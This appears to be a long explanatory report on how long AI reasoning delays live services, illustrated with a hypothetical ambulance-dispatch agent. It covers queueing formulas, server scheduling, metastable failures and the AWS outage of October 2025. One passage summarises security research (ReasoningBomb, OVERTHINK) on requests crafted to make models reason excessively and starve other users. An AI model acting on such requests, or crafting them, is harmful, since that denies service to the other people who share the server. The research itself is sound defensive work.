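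Tang and colleagues tested 12 models on 50 tasks, 30 of them on imitation websites, where the model had to do things like win an auction or book a cinema seat before someone else did. The best success rate was 44%. At high effort, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 70% of tasks when the clock stopped while it thought and 14% when the clock kept running. Its slow connection explained only part of the drop, because it still succeeded in just 30% when Tang and colleagues counted one second per 64 tokens for every model, regardless of its real speed.

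On that token clock, lower effort raised Opus 5's success rate to 44% but reduced Kimi-K3's from 36% at high effort to 24% at low effort. So reducing effort under time pressure does not help every model.

An AI judge sorted the 2,326 failures on the real clock and attributed 19% to poorly judged deliberation. In one of these, Gemini 3.8 Flash had ten seconds to make a board game move. It noted the deadline, then repeatedly rechecked the same coordinates for 12.5 seconds. Another 22% came from missing a change or acting at the wrong moment. The remaining 59% had other causes, such as misunderstanding the task or clicking in the wrong place, so a faster model would still have failed many of these tasks.

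### Robots and errands

Robots are a harsher test because a falling robot keeps falling while the model thinks. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had language models control simulated and real robots at Anthropic. Keeping a legged robot upright in real time takes about 83 commands a second. Even without reasoning, the models issued only one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator between commands whenever a model controlled the joints directly, so those results show the best a model could do if it were hundreds of times faster.

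The models did better when they wrote a control program or gave directions to a ready-made walking controller. More reasoning made little difference on most tasks, though it helped Claude Mythos Preview navigate. In a few informal runs with a real four-legged robot, no model completed a lap of the office corridors. They failed mostly because of poor vision and memory, so faster answers would be of limited use for such a robot. In one case, the robot caught its leg in a bin that the model had judged to be out of its way.

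*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, is the closest of these tests to ordinary office work. It gave models errands on a simulated phone whose clock ran while they reasoned. In one, the model asks colleagues who should order a cab, and must order it itself if nobody answers within three minutes. GPT-5, which is now more than a year old, completed 32% of the general errands with minimal reasoning, 53% with low and 69% with high. On the errands with time limits, it completed 5.2% with minimal reasoning, 2.3% with low and none with high. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting thinking time, its score on the timed errands with high reasoning rose to 34%.

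A buyer who compared only the first set of scores would choose high reasoning, the one setting that never met a time limit. The errands are simpler than a dispatcher's work, however. The instructions specify what the model should do if nobody replies, so it does not have to weigh competing claims. It also handles one errand at a time, and a late cab does not delay the next request.

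## How one hard case delays all the others

The ambulance dispatcher takes one call at a time, so a slow decision on one call also delays people whose cases are simple. In the tests with a running clock, a slow decision hurt only the game or errand in which it was made.

Suppose calls come exactly a minute apart and one of them takes the agent 240 seconds. Four routine calls arrive 60, 120, 180 and 240 seconds after the agent starts on it. The agent then takes them in order at 8 seconds each, so the callers wait 180, 128, 76 and 24 seconds before it turns to them, almost seven minutes in total. Engineers call this head-of-line blocking, because the job at the head of the line blocks the shorter ones behind it.

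### Why a lightly used agent can have a long queue

Queueing theory predicts waits from how often jobs arrive and how long each one takes. The dispatcher's arrival rate is one call per 60 seconds. Its service time, meaning the time it spends on a call, averages 19.6 seconds. Multiplying the two gives the utilisation, which is the share of time the agent is busy:

19.6 ÷ 60 = 0.327, or 33%

If utilisation exceeded 100%, work would arrive faster than the agent could do it, and the queue would grow without limit. The dispatcher would reach 100% at one call every 19.6 seconds, so at one call a minute it seems to have plenty of spare capacity.

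Utilisation depends only on the average service time. An agent that took 19.6 seconds over every call would be as busy as the dispatcher, but no call would have to wait behind a four-minute one. The two agents differ only in how much their service times vary, and that variation affects the wait as much as the average does.

### The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula

Felix Pollaczek published a formula in 1930 that accounts for both, and Aleksandr Khinchin recast it two years later. It applies to a single server that takes jobs in order of arrival, when the jobs arrive at random:

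mean wait = (arrival rate × mean squared service time) ÷ (2 × idle share)

The idle share is 1 minus the utilisation. The mean squared service time comes from squaring each service time and then averaging the squares. If every call is routine and takes 8 seconds, the steps are:

- Idle share: 1 − 8 ÷ 60 = 0.867
- Mean squared service time: 8² = 64
- Mean wait: (64 ÷ 60) ÷ (2 × 0.867) = 0.6 seconds

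If one call in twenty takes 240 seconds, they become:

- Mean service time: 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 240 = 19.6 seconds
- Idle share: 1 − 19.6 ÷ 60 = 0.673
- Mean squared service time: 0.95 × 8² + 0.05 × 240² = 60.8 + 2,880 = 2,940.8
- Mean wait: (2,940.8 ÷ 60) ÷ (2 × 0.673) = 36 seconds

Hard calls are 5% of calls but contribute 98% of the mean squared service time. The mean wait depends on the square because a longer call is more likely to be in progress when somebody rings and also has longer left to run. The agent is on a hard call 20% of the time, and a person who rings during one waits an average of 120 seconds for it to end, which adds 24 seconds to the mean wait. Routine calls in progress add another half second. Waiting for people already in the queue to be served adds the other 12 seconds.

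Few callers wait close to 36 seconds. About two thirds find the agent free and don't wait at all, while the rest wait almost two minutes on average. A centre that tracked only the typical caller's wait would miss these delays.

Capping the hard calls at 60 seconds has a large effect:

- Mean service time: 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 60 = 10.6 seconds
- Idle share: 1 − 10.6 ÷ 60 = 0.823
- Mean squared service time: 60.8 + 0.05 × 60² = 240.8
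- Mean wait: (240.8 ÷ 60) ÷ (2 × 0.823) = 2.4 seconds

The cap cuts a hard call from four minutes to one, which reduces the square of its length to a sixteenth. This does not establish whether one minute is enough for the controller to handle a hard call.

The calculated waits depend heavily on the invented numbers. Davidson's measurements suggested that a hard call might take 32 or 89 seconds instead of 240, and the formula gives much shorter waits for those times.

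| Service times | Time busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| All calls 8 s | 13% | 0.6 s |
| One in twenty 32 s, the rest 8 s | 15% | 1.1 s |
| One in twenty 89 s, the rest 8 s | 20% | 4.8 s |
| All calls 19.6 s | 33% | 4.8 s |
| One in twenty 240 s, the rest 8 s | 33% | 36 s |
| One in ten 240 s, the rest 8 s | 52% | 101 s |

A dispatch centre would therefore need to know its busiest hours and time its own agent, paying most attention to the agent's longest deliberations. If twice as many people called, the mean wait would be 141 seconds, about four times as long.

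Real emergencies also come in clusters, for example on an icy morning, which makes queues longer than the formula predicts. John Kingman's 1961 approximation accounts for this. If the gaps between calls varied twice as much as they do with random arrivals, it would give a mean wait for the dispatcher of about 51 seconds, though it is most accurate for busier systems. Neither formula accounts for people who ring again because nobody has answered, and these repeat calls can prolong an overload after its cause has passed.

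In *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers*, Ozbas and Bastopcu (2026) applied the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula to a reasoning model. They measured Qwen3-8B's speed and accuracy on six kinds of question and assumed that one question arrived every ten seconds on average. Their fitted figures imply that allowing 500 reasoning tokens for every question would keep the server busy 64% of the time and make questions wait about 6 seconds on average. The allocation that scored best on their combined measure of accuracy and delay would cut that wait to about half a second.

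That allocation gave about 340 tokens each to school mathematics and a set of mixed reasoning tasks, 30 to science questions, and none to the other three kinds of task. One of those three was a difficult mathematics competition, on which the model would get no correct answers without reasoning, according to Ozbas and Bastopcu's fitted curve. Giving up on the hardest cases shortens the queue, but in a dispatch centre it would mean giving up on patients. The result also depends on how much weight Ozbas and Bastopcu gave to accuracy, and a higher weight would have given the hard problems some reasoning tokens.

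### Requests made to provoke long reasoning

Security researchers have studied the same effect using requests written to make a model reason for a very long time. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a server that handled short factual questions in order of arrival, and replaced some of the questions with such requests. When these made up 10% of the total, they took 64.3% of the computing time, and the server's output for everyone else fell from 8.52 to 4.28 requests a minute. Even at 1% of the total, they took 20.7% of the time.

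These figures are for a limit of about 32,000 tokens per response. With a limit of about 4,000, the long requests took 27.4% of the time, and other users' throughput fell by 28.5%. The provoked requests affected the server much as hard calls affect the dispatcher, although nobody makes those calls hard on purpose.

A centre might not notice the problem by checking whether answers are correct. In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) increased models' reasoning tokens up to 46-fold while the models still answered the original questions correctly.

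The simulation probably overstates the harm to users of a large commercial service. Each simulated request occupied all eight of the server's graphics processors until it was finished. That is a fair model of a dispatcher that takes one call at a time, but most language model servers process several requests at once.

### Servers that work on many requests at once

A modern server processes many requests together, generating one token for each request at each step. New requests can join at any step, and finished ones leave. Engineers call this continuous batching. *Clairvoyant* (2026), a paper on scheduling, points out that continuous batching stops short requests from queueing behind long ones, as long as the server has enough memory for all of them.

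Memory runs short because the server's KV cache stores intermediate results for every token a request has read or written. When memory is full, the server must either make new requests wait or interrupt some already running.

*PASCAL* (Cho, Bang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A server has memory for two requests, and three arrive one step apart. The first two start as soon as they arrive. If the server takes requests in order, the third cannot start until the first has finished all eight of its tokens, and the third's first token appears seven steps after it arrived. If the server instead interrupts each request after four tokens, the third produces its first token within three steps, but as a result the second pauses for three steps in the middle of its answer.

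A call's memory use, measured as tokens stored multiplied by time, grows faster than the length of its reasoning. The dispatcher's 12,000-token call stores an average of 6,000 generated tokens over 240 seconds, while a 400-token call stores an average of 200 over 8 seconds, so the hard call uses 900 times as much. Counting the input narrows this gap, because the server must store it for both calls. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect in a comparison of reasoning models with ordinary models of the same size. The ordinary models typically used less than 3% of the cache memory, while use by the reasoning models swung between 3% and 70% in extreme cases. A few slow requests also kept running long after the rest of their batch had finished.

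*Queuing for Inference* (Ni and Tripathi, 2026) extends the classical queue to include this memory. In its model, a request slows down once it outgrows the memory available to it. In one example, the request slows to 30% of normal speed, which by the paper's formula reduces the number of requests the server can keep up with by about 40%. If very long requests are more common, the reduction is about 50%, even though the average length is nearly the same. The model still handles only one request at a time, so it doesn't capture the effects of sharing.

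*Mind the Delay* (2026) shows mathematically that as a server takes on more requests at once, the wait to start shrinks rapidly, but each request progresses more slowly because it gets a smaller share of the server. Barazandeh and colleagues measured the effect by running Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor and sending it bursts of 8 or 56 requests, most of which involved reasoning.

| | 8 requests | 56 requests |
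|---|---|---|
| Total output, tokens per second | 140 | 438 |
| Speed of each reasoning answer, tokens per second | 36 | 17 |
| Mean time until a reasoning answer arrived | 39 s | 87 s |
| Reasoning answers that met a 45-second deadline | 79.2% | 1.4% |

An operator watching only total output would have concluded that the busier server was doing three times as well. Of the extra 48 seconds, 40 came from slower generation and most of the rest from a later start. More requests therefore raised mainly the seconds per token in the delay formula, but also the waiting time.

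The hospital's discharge letters might be delayed less than this suggests. In another test, Barazandeh and colleagues kept the burst at 56 requests but switched 42 of them from quick answers to reasoning. The answers to six other requests arrived only 0.15 seconds later on average. The number of requests sharing the server affected these six far more than how long the others reasoned. But their answers were only seven tokens long, and they started at the same moment as all the other requests. A letter of several hundred tokens, requested after long deliberations had already filled the memory, could be delayed more, and the experiment did not test that.

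### Letting short requests go first

Reordering a queue can reduce the average wait without extra hardware. In a toy example in *Ranking Before Serving* (2025), taking the shortest requests first cuts the average delay from 21.67 to 1.19 seconds per token. The dispatcher would gain much less from taking routine calls before hard ones if it still finished every call it had started. The mean wait for routine calls would fall only from 36 to 28 seconds, and hard calls would wait 42 seconds. Most of the delay comes from the hard call in progress, which reordering doesn't shorten.

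Pausing a hard call whenever a routine one comes in works much better. Routine calls would wait 0.6 seconds, the same as if there were no hard calls. A hard call would take an average of 316 seconds from arrival to decision, compared with 276 if the agent took every call in order.

This calculation assumes that the agent knows which calls are routine and that pausing adds no overhead. Length is hard to predict, even for a repeated request. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt 20 times in *Beyond Prediction*. On ordinary conversation, the length of a DeepSeek reasoning model's output typically varied by 22% to 47% of its average. The dispatcher could avoid prediction by starting every call and pausing any that passed, say, 400 tokens.

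Pausing a request creates extra work on a server with limited memory. To make room, the server must either move the request's cache elsewhere and bring it back later, or discard the cache and recompute it. In Ni and Tripathi's model, this work grows with the memory the request has built up, so interrupting a request takes more work the longer the AI has reasoned about it. They found that the scheduling rule that gives the shortest average time when interruptions create no extra work can waste a lot of capacity when they do. Their alternative limits how often the server may interrupt a request.

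Long requests can also wait indefinitely if short ones keep overtaking them. Li, Chen and colleagues designed a scheduler, UniBoost, to prevent this. It subtracts a bonus from each request's arrival time, larger for shorter requests, and serves the request with the earliest adjusted time. If routine calls had a one-minute bonus and hard calls had none, a routine call could overtake a hard call that arrived up to a minute before it, but not one that arrived earlier than that. UniBoost also reconsiders a request only when its output has roughly doubled, so a 10,000-token request is interrupted at most six times.

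UniBoost was tested on a workload in which 70% of requests were reasoning tasks, against a scheduler that knew every request's length in advance and favoured the one with the least left to write. UniBoost's 99th-percentile completion time (the time within which 99% of requests finish) was 35% shorter, but its average completion time was 19% longer. A dispatch centre would probably prioritise the slowest requests over the average, because they are the most likely to miss a deadline.

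PASCAL instead favours requests that are still reasoning over those already writing an answer, because an answer only needs to appear as fast as people can read it. In tests with a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this reduced the longest waits for the first visible token by up to 72%. On the hospital's shared server, a rule like this would put the dispatcher's reasoning ahead of the letters. It would do little on a server used only for dispatch, where the answers are short and nearly all the work is reasoning.

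Schedulers can also misjudge an agent that works in several steps. *Frontier* (2026) describes a scheduler that measured each request only by the size of its current round, so it treated a long session with a short last round like any other short request. In the same way, an agent that consulted a map and then a list of hospital beds could look like a series of small jobs, even if the whole decision took minutes.

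### When the decisions draw on the same ambulances

These schedulers treat requests as independent, meaning that the answer to one doesn't change what another needs. Ambulance calls aren't independent because they compete for the same crews, and this limits every remedy for the queue.

Handling the shortest cases first would favour the wrong people. A case about a sprained wrist may need only a few hundred tokens, while the man with chest pain is part of a hard case because someone else also has a strong claim, so he would wait behind the person with the sprained wrist. Ranking cases by urgency would avoid this, but the urgent hard cases would then go first and delay everyone else again.

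Pausing the hard call creates another problem. The call is hard because only one ambulance is free. If the agent pauses it to deal with the sprained wrist and sends that ambulance, the choice it was weighing no longer exists, and it has to start again with the new facts. If it holds the ambulance instead, it has to tell the caller with the wrist to wait, so the pause gets that caller an answer but not an ambulance.

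Separate capacity means one agent for routine calls and another for hard ones. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives an average wait of 0.6 seconds for routine calls and 30 seconds for hard ones. The centre would have to sort the calls before the agents began work on them, but the sorting need not be perfect. If one hard call in ten went to the routine agent by mistake, routine calls would still wait only about 3.4 seconds on average. The drawback is that the hard-call agent would be idle 80% of the time.

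Two identical agents that share one queue do not need calls to be sorted. No exact formula exists for this arrangement in general, but a common approximation gives a mean wait of about 2 seconds, since a caller waits only if both agents are busy. The second agent could also work on the same call as the first. Barazandeh and colleagues calculated what would happen if a laboratory requested a quick answer and a reasoned one together, and used the quick one only when the reasoned one was late. In the calculation, this earned 0.008 points more per decision than the better of the two methods alone, on a scale where accepting a good sample earns 1 point. It cost 1.78 times as much as reasoning alone, and in a live test the gain was small enough to be due to chance. On a shared server, the extra requests would also slow everyone's answers.

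With either arrangement, two agents may be deciding about the same ambulance. While one spends four minutes choosing between the man and the woman, there is a more than 98% chance that someone else will ring. If the centre reserves the ambulance until the first agent has decided, the other agent can answer new callers quickly but has no crew to send them. If the centre leaves the ambulance available, the other agent will often send it elsewhere, wasting the first agent's deliberation. A second agent therefore removes the queue for decisions but not the queue for ambulances, which grows longer when a crew stays parked during four minutes of deliberation.

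Extra agents help most when several ambulances are free, because another agent can then send a different crew to new callers. But agents usually have to choose between two patients when crews are scarce, so the longest deliberations tend to happen when a second agent can help least.

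## When a slowdown spreads and outlasts its cause

After a four-minute call, the ambulance dispatcher needs only 32 seconds to clear the four routine calls that came in meanwhile, and then the delay is over. Other slowdowns last for hours after their cause has gone, or spread to services that were working normally.

### Overload, cascading failure and metastable failure

A plain overload ends by itself: once arrivals fall below capacity again, the service works through its backlog and returns to normal.

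In a cascading failure, a problem in one service causes problems in others. If the dispatcher stalls, crews sit idle and hospitals can't tell which beds to clear. Stalled robotaxis similarly held up other traffic in San Francisco in December 2025.

A metastable failure is an overload that keeps itself going after its original cause is gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) calls the original cause the "trigger" and the process that prolongs the overload the "sustaining effect". The sustaining effect is a loop that somebody has to break to end the failure.

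A cascading failure isn't always metastable, since the other services may recover as soon as the first one does. A metastable failure can also stay inside a single server, but many involve several systems, and engineers often report these as cascading failures.

### A retry storm

The most common sustaining effect is the retry. A program that gets no answer in time usually sends its request again. This helps if the first request got lost, but it adds work if the server is merely slow. In an example from Huang and colleagues, background activity briefly slows a server down.

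| Stage | Capacity (requests per second) | Requests arriving per second |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1,000 | 700 |
| Background activity slows the server | 600 | 700 |
| Requests time out and programs retry | 600 | 1,400 |
| Background activity stops | 1,000 | 1,400 |

In the last row the server is back at full capacity, and its users still want only 700 answers a second. But it receives each request twice, so it stays overloaded and answers late, which triggers more retries.

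Huang and colleagues derive a load below which this cannot happen. If retries are the only sustaining effect, it is

safe load = normal capacity ÷ the most times a program may send one request

With one retry, the server's safe load is 1,000 ÷ 2 = 500 requests a second. At 700 it normally works well, but a large enough trigger can cause an overload that outlasts the trigger. Allowing two retries lowers the safe load to 333, and with unlimited retries no load is safe. To end the overload, engineers can temporarily hold users' requests below 500 a second, stop the retries or add capacity.

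The dispatcher would be vulnerable too. Suppose the crews' tablets time out after 60 seconds and may resend a request up to three times, and the agent starts afresh on every copy. At an average of 19.6 seconds per call, the agent can handle about three calls a minute. Because each request could arrive four times, its safe load is a quarter of that, 0.77 calls a minute, and it receives one. An agent that is normally busy a third of the time could therefore become permanently overloaded.

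Even without a trigger, every hard call would miss the 60-second limit, and the agent would work on it four times. That alone would raise the agent's busy time from 33% to 93%. With at most one retry, the safe load would be about 1.5 calls a minute, above the actual load, but hard calls would still never be answered in time.

Small differences can decide whether a system recovers. Huang and colleagues sent a database about 6,200 requests a second from programs that gave up after 3 seconds and retried up to four times. They then briefly cut the processor time available to the main server:

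- After a 78% cut for 10 seconds, the database recovered.
- After an 80% cut for 10 seconds, it had not recovered when the test ended several minutes later, and its useful output was down by about 90%.
- After an 80% cut for 9 seconds, it recovered.
- After an 80% cut for 10 seconds with about 30% fewer requests, it recovered.

A dispatch centre that came through one very long deliberation unharmed could not conclude that it would survive a slightly longer one.

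### How often it happens, and where to look for it

Huang and colleagues found 21 metastable failures in more than 600 public incident reports, including four each at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Retries sustained more than half of them. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors or hidden bugs, and about 35% of the incidents involved a spike in load. Outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one lasted more than three days. In over 55% of cases, engineers recovered the service by directly reducing its load.

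Many reports lacked detail, so the researchers had to use their judgement. Companies also publish reports mainly about serious outages, so the survey is better evidence of how severe these failures are than of how often they happen. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes metastability as rare among failures in general but surprisingly common among the cloud outages that make the news.

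Later research has tried to find vulnerable systems before they fail. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by AWS engineers, uses a fast mathematical model to pick out risky settings, then checks them in simulations and finally in tests on real equipment. Its example is a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients wait 5 seconds and retry up to five times. In a simulation, the load rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then fell back to 5. The server stayed overloaded for the remaining half hour when its queue could hold 150 requests, but it recovered when the queue could hold only 35.

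A full queue of 150 requests takes 15 seconds to work through, so the clients have given up by the time the server reaches their requests. A queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, and the answers arrive in time. A shorter queue can therefore make a service more reliable, though a dispatch centre would need somewhere else to send the callers it turned away.

*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025, at the networking workshop HotNets) treats a system as units of work flowing between queues. It proves that, within this model, a metastable state requires a feedback cycle, in which some quantity depends on its own earlier value. Such a cycle is not enough by itself, because the length of an ordinary queue also depends on its length a moment ago. The model also allows for less familiar failures. A particular sequence of inputs can be a trigger even if it contains no large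 spike, and a system can get stuck in a repeating oscillation, which the researchers have seen in their own data centres.

Their result gives designers a reason to look for loops, and a dispatcher that weighs values might have one that an ordinary server lacks. The centre's points system gives patients more weight the longer they wait, so a delay brings moderately urgent patients level with very urgent ones and creates more near ties. If near ties take longer to decide, the delay grows and creates still more of them. This loop is hypothetical, but a centre could use a simulation to check whether the share of decisions that are near ties rises with the length of the queue.

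### Language-model servers that stayed overloaded

In November 2026, three research groups showed that servers running language models can suffer metastable failures. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) sent a server calls at 60% of its capacity, except during a 107-second burst at 2.7 times capacity. Clients gave up on a call after two minutes. Without retries, normal service returned 8 or 9 minutes after the burst. When clients retried up to three times, the server delivered no responses to calls that arrived in the 12 minutes after the burst. Three retries on top of the original call can raise the load from 60% to 240% of capacity, so retries could keep the server overloaded even after the burst ended.

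Zhang and Wang tried having the server stop working on a request once the client had given up, but still only 12% to 38% of the later calls were delivered. A retry typically reached the front of the queue less than half a second before it timed out. The server then dropped it, and the client sent another. In the runs they traced, 79% to 85% of the prompt text the server processed belonged to requests it later abandoned.

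Limiting retries to 10% of first attempts restored service but left many calls from the burst unanswered. Attaching each retry to the work already in progress got every call from the burst onwards an answer, though some were late. This worked only if the server had not cancelled the original work when the client gave up. If the dispatcher worked this way, a crew's tablet that asked again after 60 seconds would join the deliberation already under way instead of starting a new one.

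The other two experiments showed a feedback loop that does not need retries. An AI agent sends its whole conversation back to the model at every step. The earlier text is normally still in the server's KV cache, so the server processes only the new part. If too many agents are active at once, the cache can't hold all their conversations. The server then has to process whole conversations again, which slows every agent down. Slower agents stay active longer, so as new ones arrive, the cache runs even shorter of space.

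*When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which arrivals doubled for ten minutes and then returned to normal. Among agents arriving in the next hour, completed sessions fell from 138 to 17, and the typical wait for a first token rose from 0.2 seconds to about 60. Before the surge, the server was using only a twelfth of its capacity for reading text, so the usual measures gave little warning. In a second test, which used a burst of short sessions, ending those sessions by force restored service within two minutes.

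Huang and Liu (2026), in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, ran the same base workload twice in each of 12 pairs, once with a five-minute burst and once without. In nine pairs, only the run with the burst stayed degraded until the end, 70 minutes later. In no pair did only the run without the burst do so. Both runs degraded in two pairs, so chance variation in ordinary arrivals can also trigger a slowdown. Once a server had collapsed, turning new sessions away restored only one of seven comparable runs, but pausing some of the active sessions restored all seven within minutes.

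The models in these experiments wrote short outputs, typically 160 to 400 tokens, so the results don't show that long reasoning can trigger such a failure. But they suggest that it could make one more likely, because a model that thinks longer keeps its session open longer. Lu and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations when agents spent more time running their tools.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

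At 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs lost the ability to connect to DynamoDB, a database service that AWS runs in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to the software that maintains the service's entries in DNS, the internet's address book. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan for which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans independently of each other. The failure happened in five steps:

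1. One Enactor picked up a plan and checked that it was newer than the plan in force. It made this check only once, before it started.
2. It ran into unusually long delays and had to retry several updates. Meanwhile, the Planner kept producing newer plans.
3. A second Enactor quickly applied one of the newer plans everywhere, then began deleting plans that were much older.
4. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its old one.
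5. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the service. The deletion also stopped all the Enactors from applying further plans, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

The first Enactor relied on a check that was out of date by the time it acted. A dispatcher could make the same mistake by confirming that an ambulance is free, deliberating for four minutes, and then assigning it after a second agent has already sent it elsewhere. The AWS outage involved no reasoning model, and the slow program was not weighing one value against another.

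A dispatcher can avoid most such mistakes by checking again when it acts, ideally in a single step that assigns the ambulance only if it is still free. But even if the ambulance is free, the decision may be out of date, because the man with chest pain may have stopped breathing since the dispatcher compared the patients.

Engineers restored the DNS entries by 2:25 am, and customers could connect again by 2:40. By then the failure had spread to EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. An EC2 management system holds a lease on each physical machine and checks in with the machine every few minutes to keep the lease active. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so leases expired while it was unreachable. Customers' existing servers kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on machines without a lease.

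When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to renew so many leases at once that the renewals timed out before they finished, and each failure put another attempt in the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It fits the definition of a metastable failure because the original fault was gone and the system still made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 am, after trying several other fixes, engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the system's machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28.

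A backlog of network settings then caused some new servers to start without working connections. Automatic health checks on the load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, marked healthy machines as failed and took them out of service. At 9:36 am engineers turned off the automatic removal, which brought the healthy machines back. Amazon Connect, which runs call centres, also broke down for a second time that morning, and callers got busy tones, error messages or failed connections.

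AWS says the event ended at 2:20 pm, fourteen and a half hours after it began. DynamoDB was unavailable for less than three of those hours, so about four fifths of the outage came after AWS had repaired the original fault.

### When the model behind a product slows down

Products built on a language model also slow down when the model does. According to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026), people using the Fable 5 model in Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, had slow responses and failed requests for about two hours on 29 July 2026, with 21% of requests to that model failing at the worst point. GitHub attributes this to a problem at the model's provider and does not explain it further. Copilot's other models kept working, so on average only 0.006% of all Copilot requests failed. The slowdown ended when the provider recovered, and GitHub now plans to add alternative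 routes to the models.

An answer can be slow even when the model didn't think for long. OpenAI (2026) investigated slow responses on 2 June and found that a configuration change had overloaded some shared equipment. The affected requests were delayed before the model began to process them. A customer who measured only the response time could not have distinguished this delay from long reasoning.

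### Why long deliberation might be missing from the record

A news search in December 2026 found no incident in which a language model's long deliberation over a value conflict slowed a live service, and neither did earlier research. The search did not cover incident databases, which may contain a case.

The closest match concerns a coding tool and does not mention values. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes complaints that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium on 4 March 2026, then reversed the change on 7 April after users found the tool less intelligent. The long waits affected the tool's users, and Anthropic does not report that they spread to other services.

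The simplest explanation for the gap is that few live services may yet depend on a reasoning model to make such choices. A case would also be hard to recognise. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 severe incidents into problems with infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. No category covers the model's own reasoning. The researchers also worked without the text of any prompts or answers, so a model that deliberated for four minutes would have looked like any other slow request. Status pages give even less detail. GitHub classifies incidents by severity and has a separate heading for model providers, so readers can learn whose model was slow but not why.

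The evidence is often split between companies as well. The provider can count reasoning tokens but may not know that an ambulance was waiting for them, while the dispatch centre knows about the ambulance but usually can't read the reasoning. The provider's counts can also be wrong during an overload. In Zhang and Wang's traced runs, the server's counter missed between a third and a half of the prompt text the server had processed.

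In a metastable failure, the original deliberation may have ended hours before anyone investigates. It may also have produced a sensible answer and no error message, while the retries and the backlog are easy to see. Lamport made a similar point about railway crossings, where investigators would not think to look for a driver's indecision. To detect this cause, a dispatch centre would have to log how many reasoning tokens each call used, which patients the agent was comparing, and whether the request was a repeat.

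The record may change as companies give AI agents more control over live systems. Some engineers want agents to be the first to respond when a service breaks. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, likens this to automating a control system and expects some very strange failures. One risk is that the repair agent runs on the same overloaded servers it is supposed to fix, so the overload also slows the repair. AWS's engineers had a version of this problem in October 2025, when they had to restore some of their internal tools before they could continue the recovery.

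## How long to think: weighing another second against its cost

A dispatcher that spends less time on hard calls keeps fewer people waiting, but it may send the ambulance to the wrong patient more often. AI researchers call deciding how much to reason "metareasoning". Their basic answer is to keep reasoning only while the expected benefit of a little more thought exceeds the harm the delay would do.

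*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) traces this trade-off to the statistician I. J. Good, who distinguished two kinds of rationality in 1952. An agent with Type I rationality follows the axioms of decision theory however long the reasoning takes, while an agent with Type II rationality also considers the time and effort that reasoning takes. Good applied this to game-playing programs in 1968.

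A principle also associated with Good, that a rational person never turns down free information, seems to favour thinking for longer. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* summarises the usual defence of this principle, which is that any apparent exception involves a hidden cost of learning. The dispatcher's cost is obvious, because the ambulance stands still while the dispatcher thinks.

### The value of a computation

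The best-known version of the rule comes from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who wrote *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give their formula, which in words is

value of computation = expected value of the best action after thinking − expected value of the best action now − cost of thinking

If no available computation has a positive value, the agent should stop and act.

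Suppose nobody has told the dispatcher how much weight to give waiting. The man's total is 8, and the woman's is either 5 or 13, depending on that weight. If the two are equally likely, her expected total is 9, so the best action now is to send the crew to her. If the dispatcher could learn the right weight first, it would choose the woman at 13 half the time and the man at 8 the other half, for an average of 10.5. Learning the weight is therefore worth 1.5 points, minus any points lost to the delay. But only the people who set the policy know the weight. If further deliberation leaves the odds at fifty-fifty, the best action is still worth 9, and the patients have waited longer with no benefit.

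Thinking is useful only if it might change what the agent does. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a student's summary of a book chapter by Russell and Wefald, lists two cases in which computation isn't worth doing: when the delay outweighs the gain, and when the computation can't make a difference. For example, a dispatcher that has decided on the man gains nothing from considering arguments that could only favor him.

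An agent can also use the formula to choose what to think about next. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, discuss programs that choose which possible futures to simulate by estimating how much each simulation would improve the decision. The dispatcher should check when the next crew comes free before considering a fifth argument about fairness, because the check is more likely to change the decision.

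### Stopping before the calculation is finished

Horvitz and colleagues tested the rule with Protos, a program that calculated probabilities and was not a language model. In their example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and Protos must recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. If she is put on the ventilator and doesn't need it, she faces a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. If she is in respiratory failure and doesn't get it, her heart may stop.

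The ventilator is the better choice if the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold:

threshold = harm of needless treatment ÷ (harm of needless treatment + benefit of needed treatment)

With invented values of 30 for the harm and 70 for the benefit, the threshold is 0.3.

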